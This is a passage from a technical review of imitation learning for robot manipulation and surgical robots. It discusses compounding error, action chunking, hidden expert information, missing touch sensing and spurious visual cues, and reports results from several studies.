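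### How a policy can avoid the growth

The bound stops applying if the policy breaks one of its restrictions or the demonstrations contain more information.

Action chunks break the restriction that a policy reacts only to the current state, since most actions in a chunk follow from an earlier observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turn this into a general guarantee for systems that are stable without feedback. While the robot executes a chunk, it doesn't react to its own deviation, and the system's stability shrinks that deviation by a factor of about $\rho$ per step, where $\rho$ is now below 1. Choosing a new chunk may enlarge the deviation again, by some factor $B$. If the chunk has $\ell$ steps and $B\rho^\ell < 1$, the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next. The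 required length is

$$\ell > \frac{\log B}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

For $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this means 22 steps, and for $B = 100$ it means 44. If the chunks are long enough, the policy's error when it runs on the robot is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's states, however long the task is. This requires the robot to execute the chunk, because predicting 20 actions and carrying out only one still lets small errors grow. The policy must also be stable in the dynamics it implicitly assumes, even if those differ from the real ones.

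Diffusion-type policies offer a more limited way around the bound for simple policies, because their randomness can depend on the state, which that bound excludes. In the one-number system, a policy could command $+\rho x$ or $-\rho x$ with equal probability. Half the time it picks the right sign and removes the deviation for good. With $\rho = 1.05$, the chance that any deviation remains after ten steps is about one in a thousand, but a deviation that does remain has grown about 1,700-fold. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of random policies, either the error still grows exponentially or it falls more slowly with additional demonstrations than the error on the expert's states does. A policy with low average error but rare, very large failures would also be a poor choice for surgery. And it isn't clear that real diffusion policies randomize this way, given how little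 variety Lazzati and colleagues saw in the ones they trained.

A policy can also keep small errors from growing by changing its response abruptly at certain distances from the course, which breaks the smoothness restriction. Simchowitz and colleagues present this as a mathematical possibility, but it would be hard to recommend for an instrument inside a patient.

Even a simple, smooth policy can succeed if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. This means that at each time step after the first, the recorded states have a smooth probability density over a region around the expert's path, with very little probability near the region's edge. If the expert's control also corrects deviations, the robot's error grows at most in proportion to $T$. A thousand more perfect runs along the same line would not meet the spread requirement, so the result supports a version of the broad-data view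 in which variety near the path matters more than the number of hours. The gallbladder team's recovery demonstrations provide this variety.

A cleverer policy cannot rule out exponential error growth if the dynamics are unstable and the robot has only the expert's ordinary runs to learn from. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems that the expert keeps under control but that drift away when uncontrolled. The worst-case error on these systems grows as $2^T \epsilon_n$ until it reaches a ceiling, for every learning method and every kind of policy, including random policies and policies with memory. An error of one in a million would reach order one in about 20 steps. To avoid this growth, the robot would have to interact further with the expert or the system, or the expert would have to record something other than ordinary runs.

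Zhang and colleagues take the last of these routes. The computer adds random noise to the expert's commands before the robot carries them out, but records the original command as the right answer for each state. The team mixes these noisy runs with ordinary ones. Under smoothness assumptions, and if the expert's control corrects disturbances, the squared error then grows at most in proportion to $T$. The noise doesn't have to push the robot in every direction, because it produces the largest deviations, and so the most examples, in the directions where errors grow fastest.

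Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Cloning from disturbed runs performed about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, even though the team collected all the data before training. The policy failed badly when the team recorded the noisy commands as the correct ones. The practice view is therefore right that the robot needs information from outside the expert's course, but the robot doesn't have to make the mistakes itself. Deliberately shaking a surgical instrument near a duct would need strict limits, and the team cautions that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous tasks.

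### How much of this happens on robots

These theorems concern worst cases, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how often errors grow in an ordinary task. Zhang and colleagues tested policies on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. They gave the policies the full simulation state and trained them on 100 trajectories from a deterministic expert policy. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the predicted chunks mattered much less. But on HalfCheetah, chunking made performance far worse.

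Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low-level controller. In the manipulation task, the policy outputs target positions for the robot's hand, and a fast controller steers the hand toward them, which makes the system stable from the policy's point of view. HalfCheetah has no such controller, which is why they call chunking "not a silver bullet." The gallbladder recordings also include target positions for the instrument tip, so a surgical policy that outputs such targets may have similar stability while the instrument moves freely. This is less certain once the instrument pulls on tissue.

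Several studies from 2026 question how much of chunking's benefit comes from limiting error growth, and by what mechanism. Lazzati and colleagues analyze systems in which the next state's deviation is at most the current deviation plus the deviation in the action. If the policy's action deviates as much as the state does, the deviation can double at every step, growing by a factor of $2^T$ over $T$ steps. Executing actions in chunks of $k$ lowers the bound to $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For 100 steps and chunks of 10, the bound falls from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$, which is still far too large to describe a real robot.

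A delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on the observation from $k$ steps earlier, has the same bound as a chunked one. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so fewer decisions can't explain the improvement. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the older observation helps because it predates the latest errors. They also note that errors grow much more slowly when commands are absolute positions that the robot reaches almost immediately. Growth is then roughly quadratic for an ordinary policy and $k$ times smaller for a chunked or delayed one.

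The table shows the percentage of successful runs in simulation for four ways of running a policy. "Random delay" means that the robot draws a new delay at every step.

| Task | Single step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
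| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay is enough on LIBERO-90 but recovers only about half of chunking's advantage on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to averaging, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many earlier observations. On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 trials per method, random delays matched or exceeded chunking. These results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, but they show that a policy can get the benefit without executing a fixed sequence of actions without using new observations. In both accounts, a policy can do worse by reacting to its newest observation if it has never learned how to react in that situation.

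In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), including Tedrake, who defended the broad-data view at ICRA, tried to measure directly how much error growth matters. In their simulated task, a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop. The demonstrator was a program whose actions depended only on what the policy could also observe, which ruled out the rival explanation that chunks of actions help by making up for the demonstrator's memory. With 100 demonstrations, the policy did best when it executed four actions per observation, a sign that compounding error mattered. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best results only slightly toward shorter chunks, and three rounds of 40 expert corrections had a similarly small effect.

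They suggest that Zhang and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their study used few training trajectories or an expert that succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. The gallbladder data have roughly 1,000 demonstrations per subtask, well above the number at which the effect faded in the furniture task. But the furniture task was a single simulated assembly, and pig tissue varies much more than table legs.

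Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether deviations shrink while a robot executes a chunk. In 12 simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action, usually about as large as the policy's typical prediction error, and then replayed the following actions unchanged. Over 24 steps, the deviation shrank by at least half in no more than 5.5 percent of states in any task, and at least doubled in 3 to 31 percent, depending on the task. In the remaining states, the change was smaller or too uncertain to classify. In the tasks with human demonstrations, the median growth rate ranged from 0.9 percent per step for moving a can to 2.6 percent for Tool Hang.

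Over the first eight steps alone, the deviation doubled at that pace in 40 to 85 percent of states, and afterward it tended to level off. When the policy chose a new action at every step, the clear growth often disappeared, but the deviation rarely shrank. These policies had no special training in recovery, so the result fits the practice view's account of ordinary demonstrations.

Deviations in Goyal's measurements seldom die away in the way the chunking guarantee assumes, but they also don't keep growing exponentially, which is the other theoretical extreme. When a deviation levels off, whether it is small enough to be harmless depends on the task. An instrument that settles two millimeters off course may do no harm in open space but miss the gap between two tubes. Goyal also introduced only one error per test, so the measurements don't show what happens when a policy adds a new error at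 every step, or how often the task fails as a result.

An experiment on animal tissue could settle the question for surgery. It would train one policy on ordinary demonstrations and another on the same number of demonstrations, half of them with small disturbances. Both policies would then perform increasingly long sequences without human correction or a return to the home position. If the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as the sequences get longer, the risk of failure per step is constant and small errors are not building up. If the decline steepens only for the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations, errors do build up, but demonstrations with disturbances can prevent it. If it steepens for both, the robot needs practice or frequent resets.

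## What the expert knew that the recording leaves out

A policy can fit its demonstrations as well as its inputs allow, stay among the demonstrated states, and still do the wrong thing if the demonstrator acted on information the policy doesn't receive. This failure doesn't require compounding error, because the policy can be wrong at its first step.

Suppose a surgeon has to clip one of two tubes that look alike on camera, and knows from an earlier scan which one is the duct. In half the cases it is the left tube, in half the right. If a policy reaches left with probability $p$, its average log score for that choice is

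$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log p + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p).$$

The average log-likelihood is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals −0.69. No policy with these inputs can score better, and the policy that achieves this score chooses the wrong tube half the time. A policy trained to minimize squared distance would aim for the gap between the tubes. Ten times as many demonstrations would change neither result, since they would split the same way. The recordings also show no mistakes, because the surgeon clipped the correct tube every time. Anyone inferring the surgeon's goal from the images would conclude that the surgeon didn't care which tube was clipped.

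The gallbladder robot avoids this problem because its instructions specify the left or the right tube. The people who set up the task supplied the missing fact, as the bounded-task view recommends.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between such an expert's policy and its copy the imitation gap. They prove that a copy with no training error is an average of the expert's policy over all the situations that look the same to the copy:

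$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^\star(a \mid s) \mid o\right],$$

where $s$ is the full situation and $o$ is the part of it that the copy observes.

Averaging does the most damage when an uncertain agent should do something that the expert never needs to do. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. Three open freely, and one of these gives a reward of 2 while the other two give −2 each. The fourth always gives 1 but needs a code, which the agent would have to find by trial and error. The expert knows where the best door is and opens it. An agent trained to copy the expert picks one of the three free doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It would do better to find the code, but no demonstration shows anyone trying the fourth door. In surgery, the equivalent might be dissecting further or asking for a scan before clipping anything, which a surgeon who already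 knows what to clip never demonstrates.

A more knowledgeable teacher can therefore produce a worse student. Weihs and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent has to find a goal. They varied how far the teacher and the student could see, and trained 25 policies for each combination they examined. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther.

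Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains an extra output of the network purely by imitation. The main policy also imitates the expert where this output reproduces the expert's action, and learns mostly from rewards where it can't. On the door task, methods based on ADVISOR reached an average reward of 1, compared with −0.59 for pure imitation and 0 for pure reinforcement learning. In a realistic simulation of navigating to a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 percent of the time, pure imitation 76.7 percent and pure reinforcement learning 79.0 percent. On the harder task of finding an object of a named type, pure reinforcement learning did slightly better than ADVISOR (31.6 percent to 29.9 percent), and pure imitation succeeded only 13.6 percent of the time.

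These results support the practice view, provided that practice comes with a reward. But most of the tests involved navigation, with experts that computed the shortest path, and a simulated agent can open the wrong door thousands of times without doing harm. A surgical robot would need a good simulator to practice in, because repeated mistakes could injure a patient.

### Treating a guess as evidence

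Giving the policy a memory so that it can work out the hidden fact as it goes along introduces a new error for some hidden facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's behavior correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens, which helps it predict the expert. But when the model chooses a box itself, it chooses at random, then applies the same rule to its own choice and becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked. The paper calls this a self-delusion.

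The same thing can happen with the two tubes. Let $\theta$ stand for the tube that is really the duct, $a$ for the tube the robot reached for, and $o$ for what the cameras show next. A model that treats the robot's action like an expert's action computes

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The middle factor doesn't belong there, because the robot's choice didn't depend on $\theta$. The correct calculation is

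$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

where "do" marks an action that the agent chose without knowing $\theta$. Suppose that experts reach for the correct tube 95 percent of the time. The robot reaches left at random, and a closer view then favors the right-hand tube by four to one. The probability that the left tube is the duct should now be 20 percent. With the extra factor, it comes out at

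$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 83 \text{ percent},$$

so the robot would carry on and clip the left tube, against the evidence of its own cameras. Deleting past actions from the inputs wouldn't reliably prevent this, since a series of past images also shows where the instrument went.

In the corrected version, the robot in effect picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as the expert would if it were true, and learns only from the consequences. Ortega and colleagues note that under broad conditions this converges to the expert's policy. The method requires knowing what causes what, which can't be determined from the record of actions and observations alone. It also requires that the robot can make mistakes without doing serious harm. Opening the wrong box while looking for the prize does little damage, but cutting a tube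 to find out whether it is the duct could do a great deal.

The delusion doesn't arise when the observations reveal the hidden fact, and it does no harm when what's hidden is a free choice, such as whether to grasp a cup by the handle or the rim. Either grasp works, so a robot that has started toward the handle should keep going. Memory is therefore a good remedy when the demonstrator was following a plan or remembering something that happened on camera, but a risky one when the demonstrator knew a fact about the patient.

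### Demonstrators with and without memory

Most of what demonstrators know and policies lack is more mundane than a scan. Lazzati and colleagues examined a simulated task in which a robot opens the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The human demonstrator reaches the handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulls. The images hardly change during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current image has no way to determine how long the pause has lasted.

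If the demonstrator always pulls on the tenth step, nine of ten nearly identical images are paired with "wait" and one with "pull". A policy that copies this as closely as possible pulls with probability 0.1 at every step. On average it pulls on the tenth step, but in 10 percent of runs it pulls on the first, and in 12 percent it still hasn't pulled after 20 steps. Lazzati and colleagues found that the prediction error of a policy without memory jumped at exactly this point, while the error of a policy working from an older image did not.

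Zeng and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the demonstrator. In the furniture task, they compared the memoryless demonstrator program with a second version that had some human habits. The second version stayed in one phase of the task for up to 16 steps, repeated its alignment movements up to three times, and aimed at slightly shifted points that were fixed at the start of each run. A person steering the robot provided a third set of demonstrations, and each set contained 200 demonstrations. Every policy predicted 15 actions at a time and executed between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation.

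When the robot was trained on human demonstrations, its success first rose and then fell as it executed more actions per look. Trained on the memoryless program's demonstrations, it did best when it looked again after every action, and its success declined almost steadily as it executed more actions per look. Adding the human habits to the program brought back the rise and fall. On three other simulated tasks (pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores), an intermediate number of actions per look again worked best after training on human demonstrations, while looking after every action, or close to it, worked best after training on memoryless ones.

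The failures suggest why. Policies that looked often and had learned from demonstrators with memory would hover over the table leg and align with it repeatedly without picking it up. In the kitchen, one approached the light switch, changed course toward a stove knob and collided. Each movement was something a demonstrator might have done at that point, but the policy couldn't select the one that fitted what had gone before. A robot that executes ten actions without looking gets through a short pause or loop before it can start it again, but it loses precision. Policies that executed many actions at a time often missed the socket or failed to adjust when the tabletop slid.

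The shifts from more demonstrations and expert corrections look minor next to this effect. How Zeng and colleagues collected the corrections matters for the practice view. In each round, they ran a policy until it had failed 50 times, marked the moment each run went wrong, and had the demonstrator program take over from there. The corrections fixed many missed insertions and screwing errors. But the policies trained on the program with human habits kept stalling and repeating themselves, because the corrections came from the same program, with the same habits. An expert who relies on hidden information while correcting the robot passes on the same ambiguity in new places.

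They also tried adding noise to the demonstrator's commands, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for compounding error. The noise raised success at some settings but didn't clearly favor shorter or longer runs of actions, though the test had several confounding factors.

### Longer memory

If the policy struggles because it can't see what the demonstrator remembers, showing it more of the past should help. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 200 human demonstrations of the furniture task, with between 2 and 20 frames of context. The robot did best executing six actions between observations when it had 2 frames of context, but only one or two actions when it had 16 or 20 frames.

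The gain in the best achievable success rate was smaller. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human habits, the best long-context policy succeeded 93.2 percent of the time and the best two-frame policy 90.6 percent. Each policy was run 500 times, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

They repeated the comparison on two real tasks for a two-armed robot. In one, the robot tips exactly one pill out of a bottle, and in the other, it inserts a paper slip into a bag barely wider than the slip. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

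| Frames of context | Pill: 2 actions per look | Pill: 4 | Pill: 8 | Slip: 2 actions per look | Slip: 4 | Slip: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| 12 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

With two frames, the robot did best on both tasks when it took eight actions per look, and with eight frames it did best when it took two. This reversal is more convincing than any single number. The best results differ by only three successes in the pill task and one in the slip task. Going from 8 frames to 12 lowered the best result in both tasks, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that a longer context requires.

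Longer memory has been controversial for this reason. Lazzati and colleagues write that policies conditioned on a full history typically perform very poorly, and found that a single older image worked much better. Their main benchmark had 50 demonstrations per task. In the furniture task, long-context policies trained on 200 scripted demonstrations still did badly at fewer than four actions per look, but those trained on 1,000 did best in that range. The two groups may disagree mainly because they used different amounts of data. A longer history also gives the policy more misleading cues to pick up, which the next section covers.

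Zhang and colleagues found that executing several actions per observation helped on Tool Hang, even though nothing was hidden from the policy. This is the hardest result for Zeng and colleagues to explain. They offer two explanations, one of which, the small number of training trajectories, fits their own results on the furniture task.

Their other explanation is that the expert often failed, and keeping only its successes made the remaining demonstrations depend on history. This is harder to accept for a deterministic expert. If each state fully determines the expert's action, throwing out failed runs removes some states but can't change the actions paired with the remaining states.

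Lazzati and colleagues give another reason not to attribute everything to the demonstrator's memory. Across 90 household tasks, they estimated how much the demonstrator relied on memory by measuring how much better an older image predicted the demonstrator's action than the current one did. This estimate had little relation to how much success improved when the robot executed several actions per look, and some tasks with almost no sign of memory still improved a lot. The claim that memory matters more than compounding error rests on a direct comparison in one simulated task with a few hundred or more demonstrations. It is a good working assumption for datasets like the gallbladder recordings, but nobody has tested it on tissue.

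The longest context in the furniture task covered two seconds, but many tasks require remembering what happened minutes earlier. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition with 50 simulated household tasks that take 6.6 minutes on average. In one of them, a robot holding a radio at the start sees almost the same image as when it is about to put the radio back at the end. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, report that their policy failed to tell such moments apart and then acted incorrectly. A microwave caused similar trouble because the robot had to open it at one stage and press its button at another, and the two stages looked much the same.

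To address this, Larchenko and colleagues divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the model to predict the current stage as well as the next actions. A voting rule smooths the stage predictions over time, and the result goes back into the policy as an input. The system won the challenge with a score of 26 percent, which includes credit for partly finished tasks. The team put winning ahead of careful comparisons, so the score doesn't show how much the stage tracking contributed.

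The gallbladder recordings need something similar, because the instrument makes the same return to its home position after each of the first three clips, and its next step should depend on how many clips are already in place. The task names that Hansen and colleagues attached to the recordings supply this count during training, but the robot's upper policy has to track it during an operation.

### The missing sense of touch

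No amount of memory can recover something that the sensors never measured. The data files from Hansen and colleagues contain these channels:

| Source | Channels |
|---|---|
| Endoscope | Left and right images (960 × 540 pixels); position and orientation of the tip; four joint positions |
| Cameras on the two working instruments | One image each (640 × 480 pixels) |
| Each instrument arm, including the one that held the tissue still | Position and orientation of the tip relative to the endoscope and to the arm's pivot point; six joint positions; opening angle of the jaws |
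| Adjustable supports of the endoscope and working arms | Position and orientation of the base; four joint positions |

The recording does not include force, torque or any signal of contact. The closest substitute is the difference between commanded and measured positions, since an arm that pushes against tissue tends to lag behind its command. A policy could in principle learn something from this lag, but friction in the instruments would blur it.

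The missing force data counts as hidden information only if the operators could feel the force. Surgeons on da Vinci systems of this generation normally work without force feedback and judge tension by watching the tissue stretch. If the research assistants did the same, the cameras recorded the evidence they used, and the missing force data creates no imitation gap. Working without force feedback would still limit what they could demonstrate. A surgeon with a hand on the tissue can feel how firmly it resists, and a dataset made without that sense contains no examples of using it.

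Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who cofounded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks touch is a much more general obstacle. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay Edwards (2025) dates to September 2025, he argues that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous however many billions investors spend on training them. People handle objects largely by touch, while the usual training data consist of images and movements. On this argument, more recordings of the same sort can't supply the missing information about touch, just as more recordings couldn't identify the duct. In February 2026, *Fortune* quoted Brooks as calling the vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

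Some delicate jobs can be done with little or no sense of touch. The robots that tipped out a single pill and slid paper into a tight bag used only cameras, and at their best they succeeded in 18 and 17 of 20 trials, respectively. Surgeons have also operated successfully for years through robots that transmit no force to their hands. These results are consistent with Brooks's claim, which concerns the full range of what human hands can do. They show that vision can replace touch when contact produces a visible change soon enough to act on. But a clip that has closed without locking may produce no such change, and a vessel may look normal until it tears.

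Supporters of the broad-data view can answer Brooks by recording touch as well, as Rus's laboratory does with fingertip pressure. Zeng and colleagues review several systems from 2025 and 2026 that go further and use touch or force while the robot moves. These systems combine a slow policy that plans a run of actions with a faster component that adjusts the plan. Zeng and colleagues object that the fast component usually receives fewer inputs and is tied to the slow policy's plan, so it can make only local refinements. That might be enough to keep a steady grip on the duct, but not to abandon a clip because the tissue feels wrong.

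An experiment with force-sensing instruments on animal tissue could separate these explanations. Half of the operators would feel the measured forces through their hand controls and half would not. The engineers would train two policies on each group's demonstrations, one with the force readings as an input and one without, and compare how often each policy placed a secure clip without damaging the tissue. If the readings helped only the policies trained on operators who felt the forces, then recordings without them leave out something those experts used. If the readings helped both groups' policies equally, they would be a useful extra input rather than a missing part of the expert's knowledge. Another policy, trained without force readings but allowed to practice with a reward for secure clips, would show whether practice can make up for the missing readings.

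## Which visual cues the trained robot relies on

A policy can fail even when its cameras recorded everything the demonstrator used. Training favors any feature of the scene that helps predict the demonstrator's action, including features that accompany the right action without being the reason for it. These features are spurious cues, and a policy's reliance on them is usually called causal confusion.

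*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example, in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and dashboard, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the brake light is on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

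A rough calculation shows why training favors a policy that follows the light. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes for three seconds out of every ten, and the light in each image reflects the driver's previous action. In 100 images the driver's action changes only twice, so a policy that follows the light matches the driver in 98 of them. A policy that watches for pedestrians must be right more than 98 percent of the time to score better, and pedestrians are much harder to detect than a light. But when the policy that follows the light is driving, the light reflects its own previous action, so a car that starts with the light off never brakes.

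More input can therefore make an imitating policy worse, because the policy may learn to predict the expert's actions from a cue that stops being reliable when the robot takes over. Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, since the cue is just as reliable there. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action on the screen of the video game Pong, the policy trained on that screen predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained on the ordinary screen, but it played worse. They also cite a study of simulated driving in which a policy that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4.

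The gallbladder recordings include the target position from each arm's latest command, which may be a counterpart to the brake light. A policy with this input could predict the next command well by nearly repeating the last one. According to *BPP* (2026), which proposes a way to give robots longer memory, robot policies often omit past observations because including them tends to strengthen spurious correlations. Zeng and colleagues succeeded with long histories and 1,000 demonstrations, which suggests that enough data can make policies less prone to such shortcuts. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, some policies with the extra input caught up with policies without it after many more demonstrations, but others never did.

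An extra sensor can mislead a robot in the same way. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated walking robot has to get through a windy maze without observing which way its body faces. It receives a compass reading instead, but the wind disturbs the compass. Policies that use the compass steer into walls when the wind changes, while policies that ignore it learn to navigate by position, joint angles and velocities.

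To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues train one network with many random combinations of inputs masked out. They choose among the combinations by asking the expert what to do in situations where the resulting policies would act differently, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Both methods need information that the original recordings don't contain, as the practice view would predict.

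### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, built a spurious cue into a task for a real robot arm. The robot has to take a book off a shelf. If the book stands alone, a horizontal pull works. If another book lies on top, the robot must pull vertically so that the upper book doesn't fall. The 120 demonstrations were unevenly distributed across two backgrounds:

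| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

The rule "pull vertically if there is a book on top" fits all 120 demonstrations. The rule "pull horizontally if the background is white" fits only 100, so the training objective should favor the correct rule. The trained policy still often pulled horizontally when the background was white and there was a book on top. It succeeded in 44 percent of 25 trials. A network doesn't compare every possible rule, and a large patch of uniform color may be easier to learn from than the outline of a book.

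To find the responsible demonstrations, Agia and colleagues estimated how the robot's results would change if training gave one demonstration slightly more weight. They could have retrained the policy once for every demonstration, but an influence function approximates the answer from a single trained network:

$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla_\theta J^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $\ell(\xi)$ is the policy's prediction error on that demonstration. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The term $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ approximates how the parameters would shift if $\xi$ counted a little more. $J$ is the average result of a run, scored 1 for success and −1 for failure. Multiplying the parameter shift by the gradient of $J$ converts it into a change in results.

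The difficulty is that $J$ depends on how books slide and fall, which nobody can differentiate directly. The team therefore ran the policy $m = 25$ times and used

$$\Psi(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(\tau_i)\, A(\tau_i, \xi),$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is the result of run $i$, and $A(\tau_i, \xi)$ estimates how much extra weight on $\xi$ would raise the log-probability of the actions the robot took in that run. A demonstration loses points if it made the actions of a failed run more likely. Horizontal pulls in front of a white background therefore lost points when the upper book fell. After the team removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations, the remaining set was more balanced, and a policy trained on it succeeded 84 percent of the time, or in 21 trials instead of 11.

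Simpler methods misidentified the cause of the failures. One trained a classifier to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, and the classifier appeared to associate failure with the stacked book, which was present when the failures happened. Discarding demonstrations on that basis would strengthen the false link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls. Methods that favored consistent demonstrations kept the horizontal pulls, which varied less, and barely improved the policy.

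The bookshelf result gives some support to both the practice view and the goal view, because the team needed to see the robot fail and needed the outcome of each run, which behavior cloning ignores. But the influence scores identify demonstrations rather than cues, so a person still has to work out what the harmful demonstrations have in common. Computing the scores also takes about as much computation as training the policy.

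### The right motion on the wrong object

The bookshelf robot had learned both pulls but chose the wrong one. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy's choice of object can fail while its movements remain intact. They trained ACT, a widely used policy that predicts short sequences of actions, on two simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each. The robot had to put an object into a container, whose position was fixed in the first task and varied in the second. In clean scenes, ACT succeeded in 98.5 and 99.7 percent of runs. When the team added similar-looking objects and containers, success fell to 39.5 and 14.0 percent.

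In the second task, adding three objects of the target's color lowered the rate of correct picks to 39.2 percent. When the robot picked the right object, it still lifted it 93.8 percent of the time, and 95.5 percent of those lifts ended in a correct placement. Adding two containers of the target's shape hardly affected picking but lowered correct placement to 33.9 percent. The policy apparently learned to recognize the object mainly by color and the container mainly by shape, although Chavan and colleagues caution that this pattern may be specific to the items they used.

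On a real arm, ACT succeeded in 17 and 16 trials across two sets of 20 in clean scenes. With look-alikes present, it failed all 40 trials. A modified version received cropped pictures of the right object and container, and learned when each mattered. It succeeded in 13 and 12 of 20 trials with look-alikes. This fits the bounded-task view, since a person had to mark the targets at the start.

### From a suture pad to tissue

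Surgical teams usually practice on artificial materials, and a policy trained on these materials may depend on how they look. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a da Vinci robot in *SurgVIL*. They recorded 1,000 demonstrations of the robot picking up a suture needle from a practice pad and gathered 500 video clips of needle pick-ups, mainly from public collections of surgical recordings.

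The videos show the instruments but don't include the robot's commands. To estimate them, software fits a three-dimensional model of the instrument to each frame and calculates how the instrument moved between frames. The needle driver's estimated position is off by 6.3 millimeters on average, which is a lot for a task with a needle. But the policy learns from the movement between frames, so a constant error cancels out.

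The team trained three kinds of policy: ACT, the general-purpose VLA $\pi_0$, and GR00T-H, a VLA also trained on a large surgical robot dataset. Each cell in the table gives successes in 20 trials on the pad, on pig liver and gallbladder, and on chicken breast with fake blood, in that order.

| Training data | ACT | $\pi_0$ | GR00T-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pad demonstrations | 17, 1, 1 | 12, 2, 1 | 19, 8, 4 |
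| 1,000 pad demonstrations | 19, 0, 1 | 13, 0, 0 | 18, 5, 4 |
| 500 pad demonstrations, 500 videos with movements set to zero | 16, 2, 2 | 10, 2, 3 | 17, 7, 4 |
| 500 pad demonstrations, 500 videos with estimated movements | 17, 10, 4 | 10, 5, 1 | 17, 10, 7 |

With 1,000 pad demonstrations, ACT succeeded 19 times on the pad, once on chicken and never on pig tissue. When videos replaced half the demonstrations, it succeeded 17 times on the pad, 10 on pig tissue and 4 on chicken. Across the three policies, the same change raised the total on pig tissue from 5 to 25 successes in 60 trials. The number of examples stayed the same, so the improvement came from their content. Doubling the pad demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 didn't help on tissue. The total on pig tissue fell from 11 to 5, though a drop that size could be chance.

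The runs with zeroed movements tested whether seeing tissue was enough. The total on pig tissue was 11 of 60, the same as with 500 pad demonstrations alone, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the estimated movements provided useful information. But the comparison may exaggerate the value of those estimates, because a label of zero movement trains the policy to hold still when it sees tissue, which could cancel some of the benefit of seeing it. A fairer test would use the unlabeled videos to train only the part of the network that processes images.

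With 500 pad demonstrations and no videos, GR00T-H succeeded eight times on pig tissue, while ACT succeeded once and $\pi_0$ twice. This suggests that GR00T-H's earlier surgical training had already provided some of the variety missing from the pad demonstrations, while $\pi_0$'s general robot training had not. Adding the videos raised GR00T-H's successes only from eight to ten, which could be chance.

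Policies trained only on the pad often moved to the wrong place or depth. In another test, separate software located the needle in the first image and gave the policy its position and direction. This raised ACT's successes on pig tissue from 1 to 4 when it was trained without the videos and from 10 to 13 when it was trained with them, so the software helped but didn't replace the need for varied training data.

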